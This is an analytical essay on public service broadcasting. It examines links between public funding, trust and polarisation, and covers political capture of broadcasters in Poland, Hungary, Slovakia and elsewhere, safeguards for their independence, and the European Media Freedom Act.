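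Public media funding per head correlates at 0.80 with the share of people who say most people can be trusted, and public radio's audience share correlates even more strongly, at 0.84. Both figures concern trust in other people, not in the news. The EBU suggests that public broadcasting makes whole societies more trusting, including people who seldom watch it. That is possible, but people who trust their neighbours may also be more willing to pay for a service everybody shares.

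The EBU reports a correlation of 0.57 between trust in national media and public radio's share of the audience, but it doesn't give a figure for trust and funding. It publishes only statistically significant correlations, and for most other outcomes it includes one with funding, so the link between funding and trust in the media may have been too weak to include.

Trust is more closely correlated with perceived independence than with public funding. In countries where more people believe public media are free from political pressure, more people trust the leading public news brand, with a correlation of 0.71. This fits the idea that independence earns trust, although people who already like a broadcaster may also be quicker to believe it is independent.

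Johnson and Wilkie compared 17 public media systems to draw lessons for CBC/Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster, and they claim that the biggest spenders tend to have the most trusted public media. Their chapter in the British Academy collection gives examples but no correlation. One example is Finland, which has a dedicated public media tax and some of the highest trust in the world. But Johnson and Wilkie also point out that Finland, Germany, Austria and Iceland have long taught people how to judge media and asked audiences for their views, any of which might have raised trust.

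Sweden and the United States contrast most sharply. In Current's *Why public funding still matters for journalism in a democracy*, the sociologist Rodney Benson puts public funding at about $83 per person in Sweden and $3 in the United States before the recent cut. In a 2024 survey, 77% of Swedes trusted their public broadcasters, while 47% of Americans trusted NPR, the national public radio network. However, NPR's score fell between those of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which get no such funding, so low trust in NPR may reflect American politics more than its budget.

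Trust also varies widely among people who have the same broadcaster, with the same funding. In the British Academy collection, Christensen and Stiernstedt report that 73% of Swedes have high trust in SVT, the public television broadcaster. The figure is still 57% among those who call themselves clearly right-wing, but far lower among supporters of the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party with about a fifth of the vote. These voters also have less trust in other public institutions, politics and their fellow citizens. A larger budget for SVT seems unlikely to change that.

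Extra money also doesn't guarantee a good reputation. By Neff and Pickard's figures, Britain spent more than twice as much per head on public media as Australia. Yet in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, Australians were much more positive than Britons about the effect of public service news.

### Trust can also bring money

Voters who trust a public broadcaster may support a larger budget for it. A politician who proposes to cut a broadcaster that three-quarters of voters trust will probably lose more support than she gains, but if only a third trust it, the same proposal may be popular. Over several decades, this could produce a strong correlation between funding and trust, even if higher spending never made any broadcaster more trusted.

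Joshua Benton makes a broader version of this argument in Nieman Lab's *Do countries with better-funded public media also have healthier democracies?* (2022). He asks whether underfunding public media is a cause or a result of America's flaws as a democracy. He notes that people who see their fellow citizens as a single "us" tend to support more generous public programmes of every kind. Benton favours more public money for journalism, but he suspects that even ten times as much would do little to reduce the divisions that kept American funding low.

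Distrust can reduce a public broadcaster's budget, as recent Swedish politics shows. Since the 2022 election, Sweden's right-wing government has depended on the votes of the Sweden Democrats, who have long accused the public broadcasters of left-wing bias. According to Christensen and Stiernstedt, the parties failed to agree on the broadcasters' next licence period for the first time since the 1920s. The government's majority then passed a plan that lowers the annual increase in funding from 3% in 2026 to 1% in 2031–33, which is likely to be below inflation. Most Swedish media experts attribute this to the Sweden Democrats' influence. The public as a whole still had high trust in the broadcasters, so the distrust of a minority with political leverage was enough to slow the growth in their funding.

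The effect could run both ways. Neff and Pickard think it plausible that public media, democracy and economic health reinforce one another in a "virtuous circle". Johnson and Wilkie describe something similar in Canada, where raising trust in CBC/Radio-Canada would take more money, but the political will to provide it depends on more trust. If they are right, a broadcaster that people already distrust may struggle to get the money it needs to improve, because voters may want to see the improvement first.

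Timing could help separate the two effects. If money builds trust, trust should rise in the years after a budget increase, and more than it does in similar countries without one. If trust brings money, trust should rise before the budget does. Most of these comparisons use national averages from a single year, which cannot show which rose first.

### What happens when funding changes

It also helps to follow one country over time, because its history and culture stay much the same while the budget changes. Australia offers a little evidence of this kind. Its governments made the two rounds of cuts and also froze the ABC's adjustment for inflation from 2019 to 2022. Yet Ricketson and Mullins write that the ABC's yearly surveys show high and stable regard for the quality of its programmes, and only slightly lower regard for its news. Moderate cuts may not quickly damage a broadcaster's reputation.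 But these are the ABC's own surveys, they measure perceived quality rather than trust, and a reputation built over 90 years could take a long time to wear away.

Simple before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. Trust in CBC/Radio-Canada fell by more than 17% between 2018 and 2022, according to Johnson and Wilkie. But Canadians' trust in news organisations in general has fallen by around 20 percentage points since 2018, so much of the broadcaster's decline probably has causes other than its budget.

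### The American cut

The United States has made the most drastic change. In the summer of 2025, Congress took back $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years. The decision ended nearly six decades of federal support and led the Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close. The cut comes to roughly $1.60 per American per year, which is tiny by European standards but was about half of all the public money that American public media received.

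Donors made up some of the loss. Benson reports that donations to June 2025 were $70 million higher than in previous years, and that foundations announced another $37 million in August. Together, these amounts equal about a tenth of the loss. By late 2025, many stations were already making deep cuts to local news.

In *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*, Folkenflik (2026) found both reinvention and anxiety at stations a year after the cut. South Dakota Public Broadcasting laid off the presenter Lori Walsh and cancelled her public affairs show. A surge in listener donations later allowed her to return as a podcaster. Stations with fewer or poorer listeners can't count on similar donations.

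The effect on audiences is harder to judge. They were already small. Benson cites 2024 figures showing that 8% of Americans used NPR's website each week and 12% listened to local radio news, only some of it from public stations. A station that loses its local reporters can still broadcast national programmes, so it might keep its audience for a while despite offering less. Relying on donors could also lead stations to cater even more to the well-off and well-educated people who already listen.

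There is no evidence yet that the cut has changed how much Americans trust public media. The cut could eventually provide a good test, because some stations relied on federal money much more than others. If trust had followed the same trend across the country before the cut, then fell further where stations lost the most, the loss of money would be a plausible cause. However, many of the hardest-hit stations are rural, and rural areas differ politically from cities. The president's attacks on public media may also have changed opinions more in some places than others, regardless of what happened to the local station. And because American funding was so low, even a clear result would reveal little about what a cut would do in Norway.

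The money may come back. In June 2026 the Republican House again left it out of its spending bills for the next year, and public television stations asked Congress to create a new fund for local stations, according to *APTS Urges Congress to Create a New Fund for Local Public Stations* (Winslow, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027.

In *Why We Shouldn't Resume Federal Funding of Domestic Public Broadcasting*, Tofel (2026) explains how supporters of federal funding could restore it. They lack the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, but they could put the money into a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority. President Trump could still veto the bill, but Tofel thinks he might not, because it would be one of his last chances to legislate and public broadcasting would be a very small part of it.

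Tofel opposes restoring public money to public broadcasters. He argues that it would drag them back into partisan politics and revive a system that needs reinventing. Benson responds to such arguments by asking what the alternative is, because he doubts that philanthropy can ever pay for a service that reaches the whole population. Tofel's worry is serious if trust depends more on independence than on money, because funding that one party restores and the next abolishes would not give stations security or distance from politics.

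### The Swiss vote

On 8 March 2026, Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would have cut the household charge that funds public media from 335 francs a year to 200. It was the third time they had backed the funding system in a referendum.

The vote is good evidence of public support, but it can't show that funding creates trust. If anything, it is an unusually clear example of trust affecting funding, because the public's opinion of the broadcaster helped determine its budget. People may also have voted to keep the charge for the sake of sport, regional programmes or the smaller language communities, without thinking much about news.

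Born and Lewis (2025), in *We needn't be polemical about the future of the BBC*, partly credit the broadcaster's structure for the two earlier results. That structure is based on four regional associations, organised by language, which any citizen can join. They argue that trust is higher where funding is healthy and stable, but also where independent bodies make the decisions and the public has a real say. Switzerland has had all of these at once, so we can't tell from its experience which matters most.

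### The BBC charter review

Britain's licence fee income fell gradually, and by 2023–24 it was £1.3 billion lower in real terms than in 2012–13, according to Ofcom figures in the British Academy collection. Brexit, the growth of social media and repeated political attacks on the BBC happened over the same years, so any change in trust could have many causes.

One reason for the fall is that fewer households pay the licence fee. The *Open letter on BBC funding* (2026), in which campaigners call for a universal charge, puts the share who pay at 80%. Some of the rest evade the fee, but a household can legally go without a licence if it doesn't watch live television or use iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. The BBC's director-general, Matt Brittin, told a committee that keeping the current model would lead to a "spiral of decline" in all public service media, Hibbs reports.

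The government still has to decide how to fund the BBC from 2028. The research firm Ampere Analysis estimated that extending the licence fee to subscribers of Netflix and similar services could raise another £1.6 billion a year (Priestley, 2026, *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion*). But more than 600,000 people signed a petition against the idea. The proposal also divided the cabinet, and the Trump administration objected that it would harm American companies (Timson, 2026, *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC's funding fix?*).

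By early December, ministers were again discussing a levy on every household, which the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, had ruled out in July. On 8 December she said that the government had ruled out only full commercialisation and funding from general taxation, and that it would publish its preferred option before Christmas (Inquisitr, *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy*, 2026). The levy could be a flat charge on broadband, utility or council tax bills.

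A levy could cost each household less than the licence fee because more households would pay it. Kellner (2026), in *A progressive way to pay for the BBC*, calculates the cost of a levy based on council tax, the local tax on homes. The licence fee raises about £4 billion a year. Split among the almost 28 million households in England, Scotland and Wales that pay council tax, that is £143 each, £37 less than the current fee. Evasion would also fall, since 12% of households evade the licence fee and only 4% evade council tax. If the charge rose with the council tax bill, poorer households would generally pay less than richer ones.

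The government has not yet chosen a funding model, so none of this has had a measurable effect on trust. A levy would make the BBC's income more secure, and if steady funding does help, trust might slowly rise. But it would also charge millions of people who have chosen not to pay, some because they dislike the BBC. Once they were paying, they might start using the service, or they might resent it more.

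## What keeps a public broadcaster independent of government?

A steady income protects a broadcaster's independence only if the government can't replace the people who decide how to spend it. Governments that take over a public broadcaster usually keep paying for it, because they benefit from favorable coverage.

### How capture happens

In European democracies, capture usually goes through parliament. A typical case has six steps, though the order varies and some governments skip a few.

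1. Parliament passes a law that dissolves the broadcaster or cuts short its board's terms. Ministers tend to present this as a reform that will save money or end a bias.
2. The government, or a body it controls, fills the empty posts with loyalists, who then choose the senior editors.
3. The broadcaster's income moves into the yearly state budget, so managers who turn out to be too independent can expect less money next year.
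4. Journalists leave. The new managers dismiss some, and others resign because they don't want their names on the work.
5. Coverage shifts. Stories that embarrass the government get shorter or disappear, and opposition politicians appear mainly when someone is accusing them of something.
6. Viewers who support the opposition stop watching.

Political capture of a public broadcaster is hard to undo once most of the remaining viewers support the government. They will see any later change as an attack on their channel, and the opposition's voters may no longer care what happens to it.

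Each step can be legal, and a government can take some of them without trying to control the broadcaster. In October 2026 the lower house of the Czech parliament gave a first reading to a government bill that would abolish the television and radio fees and pay for both public broadcasters from the state budget. Their staff went on strike on 3 November (Zachová 2026, *Komise zkoumá plány vlády na financování veřejnoprávních médií*). The bill needed two more readings before going to the Senate and the president, and the government wanted it in force by January 2027. Several healthy democracies fund their broadcasters from the budget, so the bill alone isn't capture. But it would complete the third step for any later government that wanted to attempt the others.

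A government that captures the public broadcaster often goes after other media too. Marius Dragomir, who has tracked state media for about two decades, describes four parts of media capture in Nemeth's *For a Democracy, It Is Vital to Be Able to Tell Facts*, an interview about a 2021 study. The government controls the regulator and state media, it uses public funding as a means of control, and its business allies take over private outlets. When all four are in place, voters have few other sources to check the evening news against. The study found that nearly 80% of 546 state and public outlets lacked editorial independence, close to the share in State Media Monitor's latest count.

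### Radio in Germany before and after the Nazi takeover

The best causal evidence on what happens when control of a broadcaster changes comes from Germany in the early 1930s. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas that could receive radio with areas that couldn't. The comparison is a natural experiment because reception depended on geography that had little to do with politics.

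In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government introduced political news on the radio that supported it and opposed the Nazis. Support for the Nazis then grew more slowly in areas with radio than in areas without it. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party took control of the radio. By the last competitive election, on 5 March, pro-Nazi broadcasts had reversed the effect. In a working paper, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues, the team behind these findings, describe the earlier effect as fully undone in one month.

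Radio later helped the Nazis recruit party members, and it incited ordinary people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that the propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired in places with little such history.

The Weimar radio news also took the government's side, so by the definitions used here German radio was closer to state media in both periods, and the experiment doesn't compare an independent broadcaster with a captured one. It does show that the same transmitters and listening habits can have opposite effects, depending on who controls the broadcasts. Germans in 1933 had no television or internet, so a takeover today would probably sway fewer people. Still, the finding is a problem for using a public broadcaster to anchor trust, because a government gains more by capturing a broadcaster that more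 people rely on.

### Four safeguards

In *Public Media Autonomy and Accountability*, Benson, Powers and Neff (2017) looked for the rules that keep public broadcasters independent of government. They studied laws, charters and other official documents from 12 rich democracies, reviewed the research on each country, and checked their reading with 33 scholars and regulators. They recommend strong charters, dispersed power over appointments, multiyear funding, and formal links to the audience.

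A strong charter makes the first step harder. NRK's articles of association require it to operate "freely and independently" of anyone who wants to control its content for political, economic or other reasons. In nearly all of the 12 countries, the rules also prevent the head of government or the ruling party from acting alone to appoint or remove the broadcaster's leaders. Vague wording offers less protection. After centre-right parties won New Zealand's 2008 election, the government replaced the charter of TVNZ, the state-owned television company, with general language about range and quality. That made it easier for the government of the day to steer TVNZ.

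A country can slow the second step by staggering board members' terms and spreading the power to appoint them. The foundation that owns SVT in Sweden had a board of 13 at the time of the study. The chair served for four years and the others for eight, with half the board leaving every four years. Each party in parliament proposed members, and the rules guaranteed each one a place. A party that won one election could therefore replace only about half the board, and it had to share those seats with other parties.

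Staggered terms do little to protect a broadcaster's independence if one person makes all the appointments. The US president chose all nine board members of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, subject to Senate approval. Their terms were staggered, and no more than five could belong to the same party. Even so, presidents tended to use the seats to reward political allies, and Benson and colleagues conclude that the board's oversight mostly made journalists cautious.

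Funding a broadcaster for several years at a time weakens the threat in the third step. It was also the best predictor of democratic health in Neff and Pickard's comparison of 33 countries. One Canadian scholar describes the CBC, which depends on a yearly appropriation, as kept "on a short leash". A tradition of multiyear funding protects broadcasters less than a law would. In 2013, Congress cut 5.2% from money it had already committed to American stations.

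Courts can help enforce such rules. In 2004 several German states refused the licence fee increase that the independent commission, the KEF, had proposed. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the broadcasters in 2007. It reasoned that if politicians decide the funding, broadcasters no longer exercise a freedom and merely carry out programmes that others have set.

Audience councils and regular surveys are meant to keep a broadcaster in touch with the whole public, which makes the sixth step less likely. They can also deter attacks. Benson and colleagues quote the media scholar Jeremy Tunstall, who observed that British politicians hesitate to steer the BBC because it usually does better in opinion polls than the government. This protection is weaker now that the British right thinks BBC-style news does more harm than good.

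None of these safeguards directly stops journalists from resigning or an editor from dropping a story. That depends more on newsroom culture, which the study did not examine.

The study also has a weakness in its design. Benson and colleagues chose Britain, Germany and the Nordic countries because earlier research already rated their public media highly, and then looked for rules they had in common. They left out Poland, Italy and Spain. Norway had only yearly funding and still ranked among the best. So the four safeguards are typical of independent broadcasters, but they might not make a government-controlled broadcaster independent. Most of the safeguards are also ordinary laws or conventions, which a determined majority can change.

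### Poland: does lost trust come back?

In Poland, one government captured the public broadcaster and another tried to undo the capture. The national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS) won the October 2015 election, and by the end of that year parliament had passed a law that let a minister choose the management of TVP, the public television company.

Devpolicy Blog's *Public service media help anchor reliable information* (2026), by two staff members of the Australian ABC's international development arm, reports that Poland's press freedom ranking then fell from 18th to 57th and that trust in TVP fell to around 22%. It gives no date or survey for the 22%. Notes from Poland's *State TV is Poles’ least trusted news source, finds Oxford University study* (2021) reports a higher figure from the Reuters Institute's 2021 survey, in which 36% of Poles trusted TVP and 46% distrusted it, the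 worst result among 15 major outlets. The next lowest was *Gazeta Polska*, a newspaper friendly to PiS. TVP was still last a year later, according to Notes from Poland's *Poles’ trust in media declines with state TV least trusted source* (2022).

PiS lost its majority in October 2023. In December the new government, led by Donald Tusk, dismissed TVP's board without passing a new law, which the president, a PiS ally, could have vetoed. The broadcasting regulator, whose members were aligned with PiS, refused to recognise the new managers. From February 2024 it paid TVP's public money into court instead of to TVP, according to the Reuters Institute's *Poland* (2025). The regulator agreed to release part of the money that September, after severe floods in the south. It had protected the arrangements of the party that captured TVP, although a regulator that outlasts the government is supposed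 to be a safeguard.

Trust in TVP rose by four points in the 2025 survey, a year when many established Polish outlets lost trust. The Reuters Institute thinks this was probably because of the government's attempt to depoliticise the broadcaster. *Poland* (2026) found that trust in individual brands was stable, so TVP seems to have kept most of its gain. But trust in news overall fell from 47% to 39%, after rising by as much the year before. TVP's weekly reach on television and radio was 25%, little changed since its board was replaced. TVP also expected to lose about €450 million in 2025, up from €5 million in 2024, which will make it more dependent on government subsidies.

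Neither of these Reuters Institute profiles gives trust in TVP by political camp, so the four-point rise is hard to interpret. Suppose the country is split equally between PiS supporters and their opponents. If 60% of supporters and 12% of opponents trusted the old TVP, average trust would be 36%. If 20% of supporters and 60% of opponents trusted the new TVP, the average would be 40%. Trust would have risen by four points, but TVP would be about as poor at settling disputes as before, because most of one camp still wouldn't trust it.

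These numbers are invented, but viewing habits suggest that something like this may have happened. Some right-wing viewers of TVP's news channel moved to TV Republika, a private channel sympathetic to PiS. TV Republika's profit rose from €7,700 in 2023 to €790,000 in 2024, and in 2025 it became one of Poland's four largest television channels for the first time.

Poland's press freedom ranking has recovered faster than trust in TVP, reaching 27th in 2026. But the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Poland 2026* (2026) puts the risk to the political independence of the country's media at 53%. TVP has so far regained a little of the trust it lost, though perhaps not among the people who trusted it before. Two years may be too short for a broadcaster to regain trust, especially with another bitter presidential election in between.

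### Slovakia, Serbia and Italy

Slovakia went further than Poland and abolished its broadcaster. In July 2024 a law replaced RTVS with a new body, STVR, removing the old management before its term ended. Parliament elects five of the nine members of STVR's council and the culture minister appoints the other four, so a governing majority can fill every seat. The change followed the cut in the broadcaster's funding and led to protests at home and concern abroad.

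Two years later, Slovaks across the political spectrum had a negative view of public service news. The government doesn't seem to have gained a channel that its own side likes, although left and right are only a rough guide to who supports its coalition of left-wing and nationalist parties. There was no earlier survey with the same question, so Slovaks may have been negative before the change. The European Commission's rule of law report raised important concerns about the media regulator's independence after recent amendments to the law, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law across Europe.

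People can lose faith in a public broadcaster without a major new law. Serbia's RTS kept its name and legal form, but during a wave of anti-government demonstrations in 2025, protesters targeted it and accused it of favouring the government and neglecting their movement. In early 2026 Serbia's net score for public service news was -23, the lowest among the 26 countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed. The wider political crisis probably made people angrier with every institution, so RTS's coverage can't be blamed for the whole result.

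Italian governments of both left and right have long treated control of Rai, the public broadcaster, as a reward for winning office. Eunews (2025) cites how Italy appoints Rai's board as one of several long-standing breaches of the new EU rules. Critics call the broadcaster "Tele Meloni", after the prime minister, and fear that a planned reorganisation will weaken it further.

### The European Media Freedom Act

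National safeguards fail when a majority decides to repeal them. The European Union has tried to put some of them beyond the reach of national majorities through the European Media Freedom Act, which entered into force in May 2024. Most of it has applied since 8 August 2025. Article 5 deals with public service media and places four duties on member states:

1. They must ensure that public broadcasters are editorially independent and offer a range of information and opinion impartially.
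2. They must appoint the broadcasters' leaders through open procedures, using criteria set in advance, for terms long enough to protect their independence. They may dismiss a leader early only in exceptional cases and with reasons, and the leader can challenge the decision in court.
3. They must give broadcasters adequate, sustainable and predictable funding, again using criteria set in advance.
4. They must have an independent body, or some other mechanism free from government influence, check that all this happens and publish the results.

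The second and third duties address the corresponding steps of capture. But Article 5 doesn't specify how much money is adequate, and governments can still choose between a licence fee and the state budget. In 2024, only a third of the countries in the European Broadcasting Union relied on a licence fee or other earmarked funds (Laugée, *Service public de l’audiovisuel en Europe*, 2026).

On 11 December 2025, the Commission, which enforces the Act, formally notified Hungary that it "fails to comply with requirements relating to the public service media", as Shelton (2025) reports in *EU slams Hungary over media infringement, threatens ECJ suit*. The notice also covered interference in journalists' work, weak protection for their sources and the distribution of state advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Infringement procedure against Hungary for failing to comply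 with EMFA and AVMSD*. Hungary had two months to reply. If the reply was unsatisfactory, the Commission could send a reasoned opinion, which is a formal demand to comply, Telex explains in *European Commission launches infringement procedure over conditions in Hungarian media* (2025). Only after that could the Commission take the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

Elsewhere the Commission has mostly written letters and waited. In September 2026 it was watching the Italian government's next moves on Rai, according to Bonini (2026). In November it was assessing the Czech government's answer to a letter about public media. *Media Freedom Report 2026* (2026), by Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, says the Commission has repeated most of its recommendations to member states for years with little impact. The Act may still deter some governments, though that would be hard to observe.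 But a government with a majority can replace a broadcaster's managers within weeks, long before an infringement case can reach a court.

### Hungary before and after the 2026 election

Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010, a single holding body called MTVA ran public television, public radio and the national news agency, MTI. Critics regarded it as the government's mouthpiece. In the April 2026 election, held before the Commission's case had concluded, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán and won enough seats to change the constitution.

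Tisza's media bill would split up MTVA, make MTI a separate agency again, and create a supervisory committee with equal numbers of government and opposition seats, plus independent journalists. InternetUA's *Мадяр реформує ЗМІ і ліквідує медійну імперію Орбана* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the bill removed all current managers, put the culture minister temporarily in charge and promised open competitions for the top jobs. Parliament passed the law on 23 June, and the managers' terms ended on 27 June, according to ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026).

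Јаковљевић (2026) reports in *Државни медији у Мађарској без информативног програма* that by early July the public channels had no news programmes, and that Orbán called this "despotic" and told people to follow private media close to his party. Later that month the government began consulting media organisations, academics and civil society groups, whose advice would go to the broadcaster's future head, as Pester Lloyd reports in *Ungarn startet Expertenforum zur Reform der öffentlich-rechtlichen Medien* (2026). In November the government set out plans for new parent companies for the broadcaster and MTI, with up to 160 job cuts. According to Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026), the reform formally guarantees independence but centralises control.

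The reform began the way a political capture does, with a new law and an early end to every manager's term at once. This is hard to reconcile with Article 5, which allows early dismissal only in exceptional cases, although Orbán's managers had hardly been appointed through the open procedure it requires. Poland's new government faced the same dilemma. Following the existing rules may leave the old government's loyalists in charge for years, but overriding the rules gives the next government a precedent.

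The equal representation of the opposition and the promised competitions are what separate Hungary's reform from a capture, if anything does. The reform will be tested when Hungarian public television has a story that embarrasses Magyar. Hungary was not among the 26 countries in the Reuters Institute's question about public service news, so there is no comparable figure from before the election, and it is too early for one from after the reform. Orbán's advice to his supporters suggests they may leave public television, as many PiS viewers left TVP.

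### Does public money always bring pressure?

These cases support the broader objection that formal rules can't guarantee public media's independence and that any public money gives politicians something to threaten. Even strong democracies provide examples. In 2019 an Australian Senate committee criticised the government for using "funding as a lever to exert political influence" within the ABC, according to Freedom House's *Securing a Vibrant Future for the World's Public Broadcasters*. In 2022 the British government froze the licence fee for two years, and the BBC cited the freeze when it announced job losses at its World Service. France let its president appoint the head of public television from 2008 until a new parliamentary majority reversed the rule in 2013.

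Japan's Broadcast Law prohibits political interference in programmes. Yet in 2005 NHK faced allegations that it had given in to politicians and cut parts of a 2001 programme about "comfort women", whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War. NHK and government officials denied the allegations. Dragomir lists Japan among the countries where the government controls what public service media report, a much harsher verdict than most.

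Public broadcasters in established democracies tend to be at least as critical of the government as their commercial rivals, even though politicians put pressure on them. Benson and colleagues cite large-scale studies of news content in north-western Europe and North America, which consistently found that public media covered public affairs in more depth, and more diversely and critically. The BBC and Denmark's DR also challenged their governments over the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan far more than most commercial media did. An earlier study by Benson and Powers found that public media were more critical of government than commercial media in all 14 democracies it covered, according to Free Press, the American campaign group that published it.

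Free Press favours public media, and some other results are weaker. In France, researchers found only minor differences between the evening news on the public channel France 2 and its private rival TF1. Most of the evidence comes from countries where the safeguards largely hold. It shows that public money and critical news can go together, but it can't be used to defend TVP under PiS or Hungarian television under Orbán.

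Private funding also creates pressure. In 2012 PBS, the American public television network, made a series about the US economy that was sponsored by Dow Chemical and closely followed the company's business interests. A year later it made a documentary about drones with money from Lockheed Martin, a drone manufacturer. A producer of *Frontline*, PBS's investigative series, said that companies and large donors had been even less willing than the government to support critical reporting.

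Many viewers remain unconvinced that public service news is independent, and 71% of those who view it negatively cite political or other influence. The Reuters Institute suggests that stronger protection against political influence could reassure supporters and address this complaint. That seems right, but few people know how long board members serve or who appointed them. They are more likely to notice whether the evening news is equally hard on politicians they voted for and politicians they didn't.

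## Do public broadcasters reduce political polarisation?

Public broadcasters may make political opponents dislike each other a little less, but the evidence is weak. Much of it comes from comparing about a dozen countries, and the result changes a lot with the choice of countries and years.

### How it could work

One argument is that public broadcasters reduce polarisation by giving people on opposing sides the same information. If a Labour voter and a Conservative voter watch the same bulletin, they hear the same unemployment figure and the same explanation of it. They may still disagree about whose fault it is, but they are arguing about the same thing. If each watches a channel that leaves out whatever embarrasses their own side, they will find each other's opinions baffling as well as wrong, and could easily conclude that the other side must be stupid or lying.

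The other argument is that commercial channels can profit from anger. They earn more when viewers stay longer and come back more often, and outrage at the other party is a cheap way to keep them. A public broadcaster has less reason to stir up this outrage because it receives public money, and its duty of impartiality forbids it to do so.

Either mechanism could fail. Affective polarisation is a feeling, and someone who knows the facts can still loathe the other party. An impartial bulletin has to report what politicians say, including their insults. Its news may also make people angrier if they think the broadcaster favours the other side, as many on the British right do.

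### How hostility between parties has changed

*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) combines 149 surveys from 12 rich democracies, the earliest from 1967. Every survey asked people which party they identified with and how much they liked each party.

1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 100. German surveys use a scale from −5 to +5, for example, so a German +3 becomes 80.
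2. For each person, subtract the rating of every other party from the rating of their own party, then average these gaps. Parties with more supporters count for more.
3. Average the results across everyone who identifies with a party.

Suppose that half of a country's partisans support party A, 30% support B and 20% support C. One supporter of A gives A 80, B 40 and C 60. Party B has 60% of the people who support some party other than A, and C has 40%, so her score is

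0.6 × (80 − 40) + 0.4 × (80 − 60) = 32

Because of the weighting, a small party that everybody hates has little effect on the national figure.

In the United States, the average gap rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. Boxell and colleagues fitted a straight line to each country's results to estimate the average change. The table shows that change in points per decade, with a 95% confidence interval, and the change since 2000. The last column ranks 11 of the countries by public funding per head, using Neff and Pickard's data, where 1 is the highest.

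| Country | Change per decade | 95% interval | Surveys | Change per decade since 2000 | Funding rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | 3.7 to 7.5 | 17 | +9.3 | 11 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | −2.4 to 12.6 | 6 | +0.4 | no figure |
| France | +2.6 | −0.1 to 5.3 | 6 | +5.1 | 6 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | 1.2 to 3.1 | 12 | +3.4 | 3 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.7 to 3.8 | 11 | +4.7 | 10 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −1.8 to 4.6 | 10 | +3.4 | 9 |
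| Japan | −0.3 | −7.3 to 6.7 | 6 | +6.6 | 7 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −2.8 to 1.7 | 10 | +0.5 | 8 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −7.8 to 5.6 | 9 | −0.1 | 5 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.4 to 0.5 | 10 | +0.4 | 2 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.8 to −0.2 | 10 | +3.4 | 4 |
| Germany (West) | −3.7 | −4.3 to −3.1 | 42 | −2.4 | 1 |

Polarisation rose in the United States and Denmark and fell in Sweden and Germany, the only four countries whose intervals exclude zero. In the other eight, the survey results are consistent with no overall change.

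Polarisation can also fall without people getting on better. Britain counts as slightly less polarised because people's ratings of their own party fell by 3.1 points per decade, more than the 2.0-point fall in their ratings of other parties. In Germany, ratings of other parties rose by 2.0 points per decade, while ratings of people's own party fell by 1.7. In the United States, ratings of people's own party hardly changed, but ratings of the other side fell by 6.2 points per decade.

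The wording of the questions also affects the measured trend. Some American surveys asked about parties in two ways, and the two trends differed by 1.2 points per decade, more than Britain's entire trend.

### Did polarisation fall where public media had more money?

An earlier version of the study, a 2020 working paper by Boxell and colleagues, covered nine countries. Polarisation had fallen in Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. They noted that all five spent more public money per head on public broadcasting than three of the four countries where polarisation had risen. Those three were presumably the United States, Canada and New Zealand, because the fourth, Switzerland, spends heavily.

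The paper makes this observation in one sentence at the end and calls it interesting, not causal. NBER's *Affective Polarization in the Wealthy, Democratic World* (2020), a summary from the American research organisation that issued the working paper, soon dropped the exception and said that the countries where polarisation fell spend more per head on public media.

The published version, with 12 countries, leaves the remark out. In the appendix, Boxell and colleagues give data on inequality, trade, internet use, private news channels, immigration and several other factors, but not on public broadcasting. They don't explain the omission, but the new countries do make the pattern less clear. Polarisation rose in Denmark and France, which both fund their public media well.

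A rank correlation gives a rough idea of what is left of the pattern. It is not in either study and simply combines the trends from Boxell and colleagues with the funding figures from Neff and Pickard. Rank the 11 countries in both datasets by how fast polarisation rose, then by public funding per head. Take the difference between each country's two ranks and square it. The United States comes first for rising polarisation and last for funding, a difference of 10, so it contributes 100. Germany is the mirror image and also contributes 100. Denmark comes third on both lists and contributes nothing. The 11 squares add up to 364, and the rank correlation is

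1 − (6 × 364) ÷ [11 × (11² − 1)] = 1 − 2,184 ÷ 1,320 ≈ −0.65

The negative sign means polarisation tended to rise less, or fall more, where public media had more public money. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would turn up about one time in 30.

Now add Switzerland. Its household charge is 335 francs a year, and an average household has slightly more than two people, so the charge comes to about 150 francs per head. Allowing for high Swiss prices, that is close to Germany's figure and above Norway's. With Switzerland second for funding and second for rising polarisation, the correlation weakens to −0.42. Unrelated rankings would do that well about one time in six. (If Switzerland ranked first or third for funding, the figure would be −0.35 or −0.48.)

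So Switzerland, a country of nine million people, reduces the correlation by about a third. Its trend is also one of the least certain of the 12, since it rests on six surveys. In the 1975 survey, all ratings of zero were recorded as missing. When Boxell and colleagues treated missing ratings of other parties as zeros, the Swiss trend fell from 5.1 points per decade to 3.1.

The correlation depends just as much on the period chosen. Polarisation in Switzerland has hardly risen since 2000, so the country fits the pattern on trends since then, and the correlation across all 12 countries is about −0.7. It is reasonable to prefer these recent trends because the funding figures date from 2018 or 2019, but the trends for Switzerland, Sweden and Japan rest on only three surveys each. Over the full period, the correlation is only −0.25 without the United States, which is an outlier in both polarisation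 and funding.

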